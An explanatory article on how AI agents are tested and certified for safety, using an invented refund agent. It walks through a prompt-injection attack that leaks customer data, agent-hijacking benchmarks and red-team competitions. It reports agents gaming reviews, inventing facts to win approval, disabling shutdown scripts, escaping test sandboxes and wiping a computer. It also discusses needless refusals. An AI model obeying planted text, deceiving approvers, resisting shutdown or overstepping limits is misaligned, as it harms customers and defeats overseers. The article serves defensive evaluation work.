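# Assessing and certifying the safety of AI agents

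## What an AI agent is and what a safety certificate would claim

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions toward a goal. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Once a company connects it to an order database, a payment system and an email account, it can change records, pay out money and email strangers, often without anyone checking its actions as they happen. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists software development, healthcare and financial services among the areas where agents are already used.

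People who buy, insure or regulate AI agents want to know whether they are safe, and many would like an independent body to certify it. Engineers have long done this for machines. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the comparison of an aircraft, which people trust because it flies repeatedly, within tolerances, in all kinds of weather. For an agent, the counterpart of weather is its context. This includes everything that can change between runs, such as the task, the documents it reads, its tools and memory, the users, other agents, and signs that somebody is testing it. Any of these can change how the agent behaves, so a certificate has to be quite specific to mean much.

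### The parts of an agent

The model sits inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and keeps its memory. Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA) use the same parts in their official definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most of the literature writes "AI".

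A tool is a function that the scaffold offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the usual set for customer service, which consists of tools that look up records, tools that change them (such as by issuing a refund) and tools that send messages to the customer. Permissions determine what those tools can reach, for example whether the lookup tool can open every customer's file or only the file of the person writing in. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores from earlier steps or conversations and later gives back to the model.

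The agent works in a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles an input from the instructions, the incoming message and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model answers with text. If it wants to act, the text names a tool and fills in the details.
3. The scaffold reads that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the input.
4. The model sees the result and proposes the next action, until it finishes or the scaffold stops it.

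The full record of one run (inputs, messages, tool calls, results and final state) is a trajectory.

The model never touches the payment system directly, so the scaffold can refuse an action before it takes effect. The model also receives only the information that the scaffold passes to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, stress that this information is very different from a tidy test question, since an agent at work receives a stream of emails, files and metadata and often has to infer unstated facts that are crucial to its decisions. They conclude that a bare model's answers to described scenarios are unlikely to represent what an agent built on that model would do, though they acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. An assessor who wants to certify an agent therefore has to examine the whole system.

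### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails about returns. It has four tools: look up an order, issue a refund, ask a member of staff for approval, and send a reply. The shop has also given it a policy, the written rules on what it may and may not do:

- Refund only orders that belong to the person writing, and only within 30 days of delivery.
- Never pay back more than the customer paid.
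- Get a staff member's approval before refunds on one order total more than $200.
- Disclose nothing about any other customer.

An ordinary trajectory is short. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The model calls the lookup tool with the customer's email address, and the database returns one order, delivered six days ago. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and the payment system returns a confirmation. The model then writes a reply, which the scaffold sends. If the item had been a $340 coffee machine, the correct trajectory would have been one in which the model sent a request to staff and waited for the answer.

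Real products are close to this. Amazon announced an update to its customer-service platform on November 30, 2026. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the platform's agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person if the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

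How reliably a rule like the $200 limit holds depends on whether it is written into the software or only into the policy the model reads. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents in an invented shop and an invented airline, has rules of both kinds. The code of its tools rejects any payment method missing from the customer's profile, whatever the model writes. The airline's baggage allowances appear only in the policy text, so the model has to work out how many bags the passenger should pay for. An enforced limit is a restriction that ordinary software outside the model applies, whatever the model outputs. In the invented shop, the refund tool enforces the cap at the price paid, but the $200 rule is only a sentence in the policy, so it holds only as long as the model follows it.

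The shop could move that rule into software too. Amazon's cloud division presented a way to do this in November 2026, and *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원⋯"실행·이력 확인까지"* (최, 2026) explains it using a refund as an example. The agent starts the process by entering an order number and a reason. Fixed software then runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment, in an order the agent cannot change. This prevents one kind of error, but the agent still chooses what to enter, and a manager who reads a wrong reason may well approve the refund.

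### Safety and security

Safety means not causing harm, and security means withstanding attackers. The refund agent can fail at either one alone. Even with no attacker, it might pay back the $340 without asking because the customer sounds desperate, or send one customer's address to another with the same surname. An attacker might send an email containing text written to make the agent follow the sender's instructions (a prompt injection), and the agent might then pay the $340 to somebody who never bought a coffee machine.

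The field does not use the term "safety" uniformly. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) use it to cover every unacceptable outcome, accidental or adversarial, and treat security failures as one route to such outcomes. NIST, NSA and CISA divide by cause. They reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed, such as unauthorized financial transactions, and they do not treat an action that results from prompt injection as the primary cause of such an incident. Under this division, an unapproved refund that loses a shop $340 belongs in different categories depending on what prompted it.

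The division by cause is the more useful one for planning tests, because each cause needs its own tests. A thousand emails from honest customers contain no attacks, so they cannot show how the agent handles one, and a thousand attacks show little about how often it misreads an ordinary complaint. How often a fault occurs also depends on the cause. An odd phrasing that triggers a wrong refund might appear in only one of 10,000 honest emails, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every day.

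Harm without an attacker can also be hard to notice. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a case that CNBC reported from IBM, in which a customer-service agent granted a refund outside company policy, received a good review, and kept granting such refunds for weeks to get more good reviews. This failure required no attacker, and every customer involved would have been pleased. The account is second-hand and short on detail, so it is weak evidence.

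### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain as something it would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is something it tends to do. They illustrate the difference with a model that can teach someone to build a bioweapon but does not.

The refund agent has the capability to pay $340 without approval because its refund tool accepts the call. Its propensity is its tendency to do so. The shop can remove the capability with tighter permissions and enforced limits, and may be able to change the propensity with better instructions or a different model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend starting with the permissions, under the old security principle of least privilege, which means an agent gets only the access its task requires.

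An agent that makes no unapproved refunds in testing may be following the rule against them, or it may be unable to use the refund tool properly. In the second case, the same agent with a more capable model could start making them. A tester should therefore check that the agent could have broken the rule before treating the result as evidence that it follows the rule.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure propensities as carefully as capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts the standard statistical model from ability testing, which compares a subject's ability with a task's difficulty. Its tests covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a habit of talking beyond one's knowledge, and systems with similar capabilities but different tendencies performed differently, in predictable ways. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the work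 to more tendencies. In this approach, each test item has a lower and an upper bound because a task can require a moderate amount of a trait. The refund agent, for example, would pay everyone if it had too little caution, but would be of little use to the shop if it was so cautious that it referred a $12 refund to a manager.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because the models will be capable of more dangerous acts. Any current model can already fill in a refund form, so a certificate about the refund agent's $200 rule is mostly a claim about what the agent tends to do, given the permissions it holds.

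### Who checks, and what they can state

An assessment is any method of measuring or estimating how safe a system is, and is usually done before the agent is deployed or at intervals afterwards. A detector is a program or model that reads the agent's inputs, actions or internal activity while the agent runs and flags unsafe behaviour. An organisation can use both assessments and detectors without certifying anything.

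ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for products, services and systems of all kinds, defines the other two terms, certification and accreditation. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that an object meets specified requirements. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. If the agent's vendor makes the statement, it is a declaration, and work by an outside consultant whom the vendor controls counts as the vendor's own. Accreditation concerns the certifier rather than the refund agent. It is a statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

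ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so a certifier cannot check whether an agent is "safe" until somebody writes down what that requires. They also distinguish verification, which can confirm that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier can verify that the refund agent made no unapproved refund over $200 in 5,000 test runs. But the shop cares about how the agent will handle next spring's emails, and nobody can offer more than a well-supported expectation about that. A certificate also does not by itself give the shop any legal guarantee.

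### Six blanks to fill

A complete certificate claim has six blanks. For the refund agent an invented certifier might fill them in like this:

| Blank | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which system and version | Refund agent 3.2, with the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and policy in use on December 1, 2026 |
| Under which operating conditions | Emails in English about orders of up to $1,000, from customers who are not trying to manipulate the agent |
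| Which behaviour the claim rules out | Refunds on one order totalling more than $200 without staff approval |
| At what maximum rate | 1 in 1,000 runs in which a customer asks for more than $200 |
| With what statistical confidence | 95 percent |
| Until when, or until which change | June 30, 2027, or any change to the listed version, whichever comes first |

Small changes in wording can change the claim considerably. Without "totalling" in the third row, an agent could pay $340 as two refunds of $170 and still comply with the certificate. The rate also depends heavily on what the certifier counts. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and 20 of them ask for more than $200. A limit of one violation per 1,000 emails of any kind would allow one violation a day, which is 5 percent of the cases where a violation is likely to arise. If the certifier counts only the large requests, as in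 the table, the same "1 in 1,000" allows about one violation every fifty days.

A confidence figure of 95 percent means that an agent whose true rate was above the limit would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test, provided that the test emails resembled the real ones. If the shop starts selling in Germany and receives emails in German, the real emails no longer resemble the test emails, so the test no longer supports the claim, even if the agent handles German well.

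The second row also doesn't cover attackers. Covering them would take a separate claim that specifies the attacks, how many tries the attacker gets, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A single average over honest and hostile emails would depend mainly on how many of each the tester happened to include.

The sentence "This agent is certified safe" fills in none of the six blanks. A certifier could issue it after testing last year's model on fifty polite emails, or after running 10,000 trials, including attacks, on the exact version the shop installed this morning. A buyer who reads only that sentence cannot tell which. Even the completed table would not tell the buyer whether anyone checked that the agent keeps customers' addresses private, because it covers only one of the policy's four rules.

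## What counts as unsafe behaviour by an agent

A certifier who fills in the third blank has to state which behaviour the claim rules out. The $200 rule is easy to state, but the shop also wants to exclude harm that nobody thought to write into the policy. A workable definition therefore has three parts. An agent behaves unsafely if something it does, or fails to do,

- breaks its policy,
- gives people something they have no authority to receive or to order, or
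- creates a risk of serious harm that was apparent from the information the agent had.

Any one of these is enough to make the behaviour unsafe. The last is the vaguest, and two assessors could disagree about what was apparent. Without it, though, the shop would have to list every possible harm in advance.

An assessor also wants to know the cause, because the shop can't repair a fault without it. Most cases have one of five causes.

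### A user asks for harm

A customer whose coffee machine arrived 45 days ago asks the agent to treat it as delivered last week and refund her. If the agent does so, the assessor can establish what happened from her email, the delivery date and the payment confirmation alone.

Unsafe behaviour is harder to identify when the request looks innocent. For example, a man might email an agent asking to check the delivery address on an order. This is an ordinary question if the order is his, but if it is his former wife's, the reply tells him where she lives. The assessor has to find out who wrote the email and whether the agent could have verified this.

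Chatbots receive harmful requests too. Qi and colleagues argue that the damage a chatbot can do is limited by the conversation, while an agent with tools can act on the request over many steps.

### A third party hijacks the agent

The attacker in a prompt injection need not be the person the agent is serving, because the planted text can sit in any material the agent reads. An attack on the refund agent could go like this:

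1. A fraudster posing as a courier company sends the shop's customers a "damage form" to attach to their claims. One sentence in the small print looks like a note from the returns team. It tells the agent to email the customer's address and order history to an account the fraudster controls.
2. An honest customer with a cracked kettle attaches the form. The scaffold turns it into text and adds it to the model's input, after the policy and the email.
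3. The model calls the lookup tool, which the claim requires anyway, and receives the customer's record.
4. The model follows the planted sentence and calls the email tool, filling in the record and the fraudster's address.
5. The scaffold runs the call, because it is correctly formed and the agent has permission to send email.

The customer gets her $64 and notices nothing.

This works because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. Ordinary software can keep them apart. For example, a program can send a database query separately from the customer's name, so the database treats the name as a name even if somebody typed a command into the box. A language model has no separate channel for the form. Developers mark the different parts of the input and train models to give the policy more weight, but this only makes the model more likely to follow the policy and doesn't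 enforce it. The shop also can't tell the agent to ignore all instructions in emails, because a legitimate request such as "please refund my kettle" is an instruction.

*自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026), a report from a Chinese computing conference, describes a similar diagnosis by Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer. Wei argues that agents' control boundaries are hard to define exactly because agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous.

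Real products have had this weakness. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

To show that the planted sentence hijacked the agent, the assessor has to run the same case with and without it and see whether the agent sends the data to the fraudster only when the sentence is present. Each version has to be run more than once, because model outputs vary between runs. Finding the sentence in the trajectory does not prove a hijack, because it is also there when the attack fails.

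### The agent errs or exceeds its authority on an honest task

A customer with recent orders for a kettle and a toaster asks for a refund on the kettle. Refunding the toaster instead would be a plain error, but an agent that refunds both because they were a matching set has exceeded its authority.

Vague requests make the second kind of fault more likely. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, without mentioning a doctor's appointment, and the agent cancels the appointment to free up time for work.

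李 reports a more damaging case, described by Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University. A student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain damage. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, which wiped all the data. The account includes no trajectory, so we can't tell whether anything in the agent's input showed that it was outside the sandbox. If so, the agent overstepped a limit it could see. Otherwise, the student's set-up was at least partly to blame.

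An assessor has to compare what the agent did with what it was told and what it could see, and rule out that planted text influenced it. The assessor also has to check the system's final state, since an agent can write "I have refunded your kettle" after refunding the toaster.

### The agent takes a harmful step nobody asked for

Suppose a manager turns down the $340 refund. The agent sends a second request claiming that the machine caught fire, which the customer never said, and the manager approves it. The customer wanted her money and the shop wanted its rules followed, but neither asked the agent to lie.

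*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and even deceive evaluators. Its examples, which it attributes to industry reports, include models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee gives no names or rates, so the examples show that such behaviour happens but not how often. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that Chinese researchers have repeatedly found agents putting task completion ahead of safety and disguising misaligned actions as legitimate ones.

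The assessor establishes this cause mostly by elimination. They have to read everything that reached the model and find no request, planted sentence or false record that explains the invented fire. It then helps to vary the manager's response. If the agent invents fires about as often when the manager approves the refund at once, it is probably just making things up. If it invents them only after a refusal, it seems to be doing so to get the refund approved.

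This can be hard to distinguish from an honest error. The agent that wiped the student's computer and the one that lied to the manager were both pursuing the tasks they had been given. The lie is the clearer case because no reading of the instructions called for it.

### Several agents cause harm together

The shop adds a second agent that checks claims for fraud. The refund agent sends it the $340 claim, and the fraud agent answers "approved", meaning it found no sign of fraud. The refund agent mistakes this for the staff approval its policy requires, and pays. The fraud agent did its job correctly, and the refund agent might never have made this mistake while it worked alone.

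*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical case in which a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent unintentionally coordinate, letting a prescription through without the required oversight. Agents can also work together against the people they serve. Ghosh and colleagues imagine two shopping assistants that recommend each other's vendors because of hidden mutual incentives.

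The assessor needs the trajectories of the refund agent and the fraud agent, and the messages between them. The refund agent's record contains the word "approved" but not what the fraud agent checked. The assessor can then run each agent separately on the same claim to see whether the harm occurs only when they work together.

### How published lists divide the field

Several organisations have published lists of agent risks, mostly sorted by something other than cause. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released one for agents in December 2025 and presents it as covering the most critical security risks (OWASP, 2025). The project's leaders go through the ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). TC260's framework covers AI as a whole and, according to China Daily's *Safety framework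 covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is not mandatory. Its chapter on risks puts those specific to agents into four classes: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool calls, and memory. Other parts of the chapter also apply to agents, and an appendix covers managing agent risks.

| Cause | Sotiropoulos and colleagues, for OWASP | TC260, chapter on risks |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for harm | No entry of its own | Attackers who order cyberattacks in plain language |
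| A third party hijacks the agent | Goal hijack; supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning | Injection attacks; hijacked goals; poisoned tools; contaminated memory |
| Error or excess on an honest task | Partly, under tool misuse and privilege abuse | Misunderstood intentions; excessive authorisation |
| A harmful step nobody asked for | Rogue agents | Behaviour that departs from expectations; cyberattacks an agent starts by itself |
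| Several agents together | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures | Group failures, under robots and other embodied AI |

All four of TC260's agent classes have close counterparts in OWASP's ten entries, and both lists sort mainly by the part of the system that fails. This helps an engineer who has to protect the memory or the tools, but it is less helpful for diagnosis because one class can include quite different causes. TC260's class for reasoning and planning covers both misunderstood intentions and hijacked goals, so the wrongly refunded toaster and the fraudster's damage form could fall into the same class.

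OWASP and TC260 have different gaps. OWASP's list is about security, so it has no entry for an ordinary mistake such as the toaster, even though that mistake costs the shop money. TC260 covers misunderstandings, but it discusses group failures under embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, so two software agents that misread each other's messages don't fit there. OWASP has an entry for polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, which describes the invented fire rather well, but none of TC260's four agent classes corresponds to that entry.

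Sotiropoulos and colleagues present their ten entries as based on experience rather than theory. They name an incident for six of them, including EchoLeak for goal hijack, but for neither of the two entries about groups of agents. Those two depend more on reasoning about how such systems could fail.

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech, a Singapore government agency, classifies risks by what an agent can do. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a particular capability. Under this scheme, the refund agent would acquire a new set of risks when the shop let it issue refunds. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, comes closer to classifying risks by cause. One of its two classifications records whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether it was intentional. Khan and colleagues build on the repository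 and want to extend it with risks specific to agents.

A certificate that read "tested against the OWASP list" would leave the buyer unsure whether anybody had checked for refunds on the wrong order.

### Hard cases

Whether an agent's action is safe can depend on who receives the information. Suppose a customer's email describes how a faulty heater burned her hand, and the agent forwards it. Sending it to the shop's returns manager is good service, but sending it to the seller of the heater leaks medical details that the seller has no right to see. Only the address in the tool call differs, so a program that looks only for sensitive content would have to flag both emails or neither. Khan and colleagues describe a hospital agent that may open a patient's record only when the clinician asking is assigned to that patient, so the same query is allowed for one doctor and blocked for another.

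Steps that are harmless individually can add up to harm. Suppose a customer buys twelve $64 kettles over three months and reports each one cracked. The agent gives twelve refunds, each within the policy, for a total of $768. Whether it behaved unsafely depends on what it could see. If the lookup tool returned the eleven earlier refunds, the risk of fraud was apparent and the agent should have asked a member of staff. If the tool returned only the latest order, the agent could not have seen the pattern, and the fault is in the shop's design of the system. In both cases, an assessor who reads the twelve trajectories one at a time will pass all of them.

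**An agent that refuses everything.** The shop's four rules all limit what the agent may do. An agent that answers every email with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" satisfies all four and would get a perfect score on a test that counted only violations. But it is useless, and customers don't get the money they are owed. Calling it unsafe would stretch the word, so it's better to report the share of legitimate requests it completes alongside its violation rate. Some refusals are unsafe, however. If a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock and the agent tells no one, other buyers remain exposed to a risk that was apparent from the email. TC260 goes further and lists refusing a user's instructions as one way a model's behaviour can depart from expectations.

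**Correct instructions can lead to harm.** The shop tells its agent to send refund confirmations to the email address on file, which is sensible. A woman who has left her husband asks for a refund on an order sent to her new home. The address on file is one the couple still share, and the confirmation shows him where she now lives. The agent followed its policy and had no sign of the danger, so it did not behave unsafely under the narrower definition. Under the broader definition that Ghosh and colleagues use, this is a safety failure. If the woman had mentioned in her email that he reads that inbox, sending the confirmation there would have been unsafe under both definitions. A certificate has to make clear which definition it follows.

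### What an assessor needs for a verdict

Many verdicts depend on facts that the action itself does not contain. Take a single tool call, a refund of $340 on one order:

| What surrounds the refund | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A manager approved it on accurate information | Safe |
| Nobody approved it, though the customer was owed the money | Unsafe: it broke the policy, even if the shop lost nothing |
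| The "approval" was a sentence planted in an attachment | Unsafe: a hijack |
| A manager approved it after the agent invented a fire | Unsafe: a harmful step nobody asked for |
| A manager approved it, but the courier's delivery record was wrong | Safe behaviour with a harmful outcome |

The payment system receives the same order number and amount in every row. To tell the rows apart, the assessor needs the policy in force that day, evidence of who approved the refund and on what information, and a check of what happened to the parcel and the money. Some of this is outside the trajectory. For example, a message reading "approved, Dana" does not establish approval until someone confirms that Dana sent it and was still a manager at the time.

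## How agents are tested

Whether a $340 refund is safe can depend on facts outside the agent's records, such as whether Dana is still a manager. A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing the shop and writing every order, email and approval. The tester then knows in advance which refunds the shop owes and which sentence in an attachment is a lie, so a simple program can often determine whether the agent acted safely.

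In most tests, the tester builds a simulated workplace, gives the agent a legitimate task, plants an attack or a temptation, runs the agent, and has a grader inspect the final state or the trajectory. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines each scenario by an ordinary user task, the place where an attacker can insert text, the harmful action the attacker wants, and the conditions for counting the attack as a success.

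### A test for the refund agent

The fraudster's damage form could become a test like this:

| Part | What the tester prepares |
|---|---|
| Workplace | A copy of the shop with 500 invented customers, a payment system that logs refunds without moving money, and an email tool that saves messages to a file |
| Legitimate task | A customer writes that her $64 kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a damage form |
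| Planted attack | A sentence in the form tells the agent to send her record to an outside address |
| Clean version | The same email and form, with a harmless sentence in place of the planted one |
| The task succeeds if | The log holds exactly one refund, of $64, on the right order, and the customer has a reply |
| The attack succeeds if | Any message to an outside address contains her address or order history |
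| Runs | 20 of each version, each starting from a fresh copy of the shop |

After each run, the grader reads the payment log and the saved messages rather than relying on what the agent says it did. Qi and colleagues recommend scoring the process as well as the outcome, for example by counting the constraints the agent broke along the way. Here that would catch an agent that refunded the right kettle but first opened ten other customers' files, a violation that doesn't show in the final state.

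Another test tempts the agent to make something up, with no attacker involved. A scripted manager turns down the $340 refund, and the grader checks whether the agent's next request gives a reason that the customer never gave. No database field records this, so the grader, usually another language model, has to compare the request with what the customer said.

A test can be faulty. If the scaffold fails to open the attachment, the planted sentence never reaches the model and the attack fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, check for such faults in BACKDROP, a set of tests that adds everyday hazards to existing tasks. They require that the agent can reach the planted text, has a reason to act on it, would do real wrong by acting on it, and already has the information it needs to decline. They also confirm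 that an agent that does nothing fails every task, and they try their grader on 21 runs whose correct verdicts they know. The refund tester could check the grader the same way, with a short script that deliberately emails the record to the fraudster. If the grader passes that run, it needs repair.

### Why one score is not enough

Besides the attack success rate, a tester needs the share of tasks the agent completes on clean emails, the same share on emails that contain an attack, and the rate of needless refusals, meaning the share of legitimate requests that the agent declines. Four invented agents show how each number can mislead:

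| Agent | Attack success | Tasks done, clean | Tasks done, attacked | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Obeys every instruction it reads | 90% | 96% | 95% | 0% |
| Drops a case at the first odd sentence | 1% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| Cannot open attachments | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

The obedient agent does very well on tasks even under attack because it still refunds the customer's $64, but it also gives her address to the fraudster. The agent that drops cases protects the data, but anyone who can put an odd sentence into a form can stop honest customers from getting refunds. The agent that cannot open attachments has a perfect attack score only until a developer fixes that fault.

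Real models show the same trade-off. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's safety report on a model), Anthropic says the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. The rate of needless refusals also varies with the instructions a model is given. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent of sensitive but harmless chat questions on its own and 1.54 percent with the standard instructions of the company's chat product. These figures cover chat questions, so the shop would still have to measure how often its agent refuses a genuine claim for a kettle.

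### The first benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that different teams can run on different agents. Three early benchmarks shaped the field, each covering a different part of it.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, tests whether agents can be hijacked. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack) and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents refuse 110 harmful tasks requested by the user rather than a third party. Agent-SafetyBench, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers a wider mix of risks across 349 environments. None of the 16 agents in its original evaluation scored above 60 percent for safety.

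Newer models have replaced all of those agents, so the 60 percent figure is a poor guide to what a shop can buy today. The test designs have lasted better. Evaluators still pair a user's task with an attacker's goal, as AgentDojo does, but they have had to rethink what a low score on a fixed list of attacks means.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, used the AgentDojo benchmark to study agent hijacking for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the tasks in the office setting, and tested them on tasks they had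 held back. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time.

The agent was the same in both measurements. The 11 percent correctly measured how it handled old attacks, but a buyer could easily have mistaken it for the risk from a determined attacker. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the shop.

CAISI next took five attacker goals and tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Somebody who emails the refund agent can easily try again, so a test with one attempt per case understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

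The five goals also differed greatly in how harmful they were, which the average did not show. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. An agent could halve its average by resisting only the harmless goals. For the refund agent, a tester should report stolen customer records separately from, say, a rude reply.

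### Attack competitions

Competitions open the search for new attacks to the public and pay for results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest ones.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held that year in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once on every kind of target behaviour. Attacks aimed at breaching confidentiality succeeded 29.8 percent of the time when hidden in outside material and 7.8 percent of the time when placed in the user's own messages. The organisers then replayed a selection of the attacks. One try caused violations on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries raised this to nearly 100 percent for most models.

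Dziemian and colleagues report on the next contest, which dealt only with attacks hidden in outside material. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* rounds the number of attempts to more than 250,000.

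An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user in its final answer. Concealment matters because people mostly read the answer and not the log. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user a cheerful overview of the rest.

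The requirement also lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16 percent of cases, nearly twice its reported rate. Fewer than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the check on the final answer. The shop would want to count every leaked address, whether or not the agent disclosed the leak afterwards.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit only the promising ones for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which is reasonable, but clumsy attempts by beginners then make a model look safer. Another measure is the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, this was 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

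About 3 percent of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the models, scenarios and rules for success all differed, so the similar rates don't show whether anything improved in between.

Unlike a real fraudster, the attackers could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single exchange. They did not study attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the same agent. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results.

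The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, who saw the models under random false names. The organisers also reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A test that uses only attacks found on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

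General ability did not explain the differences well, so a shop can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

### Results on models from 2026

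Agents have become much more resistant to known kinds of attack. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. The browser result comes from Anthropic's tests of its own software, and 129 scenarios are rather few to rule out an attack success rate of 1 or 2 percent.

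An agent can also resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for OpenAI's model, which resisted attacks in the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools. The refund agent receives most of its material through tools and attachments, so the chat figure is less relevant to the shop.

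BACKDROP suggests that attackers are no longer the only hard part. Lia and Dipta took 618 tasks from an existing benchmark and built several versions of each, with the same instruction and the same correct result. One version is clean. Others add a single hazard, and the last combines all the hazards that fit the task:

- Somebody other than the user asks for a change that only the user should make.
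- A record contains a planted instruction.
- Some text asks for a change in an app that has nothing to do with the task.
- An action fails with an error that doesn't say whether it took effect.

The last of these could happen to the refund agent at any time. If the payment system times out after a $64 refund, an agent that tries again without checking whether the first refund went through may pay the customer $128.

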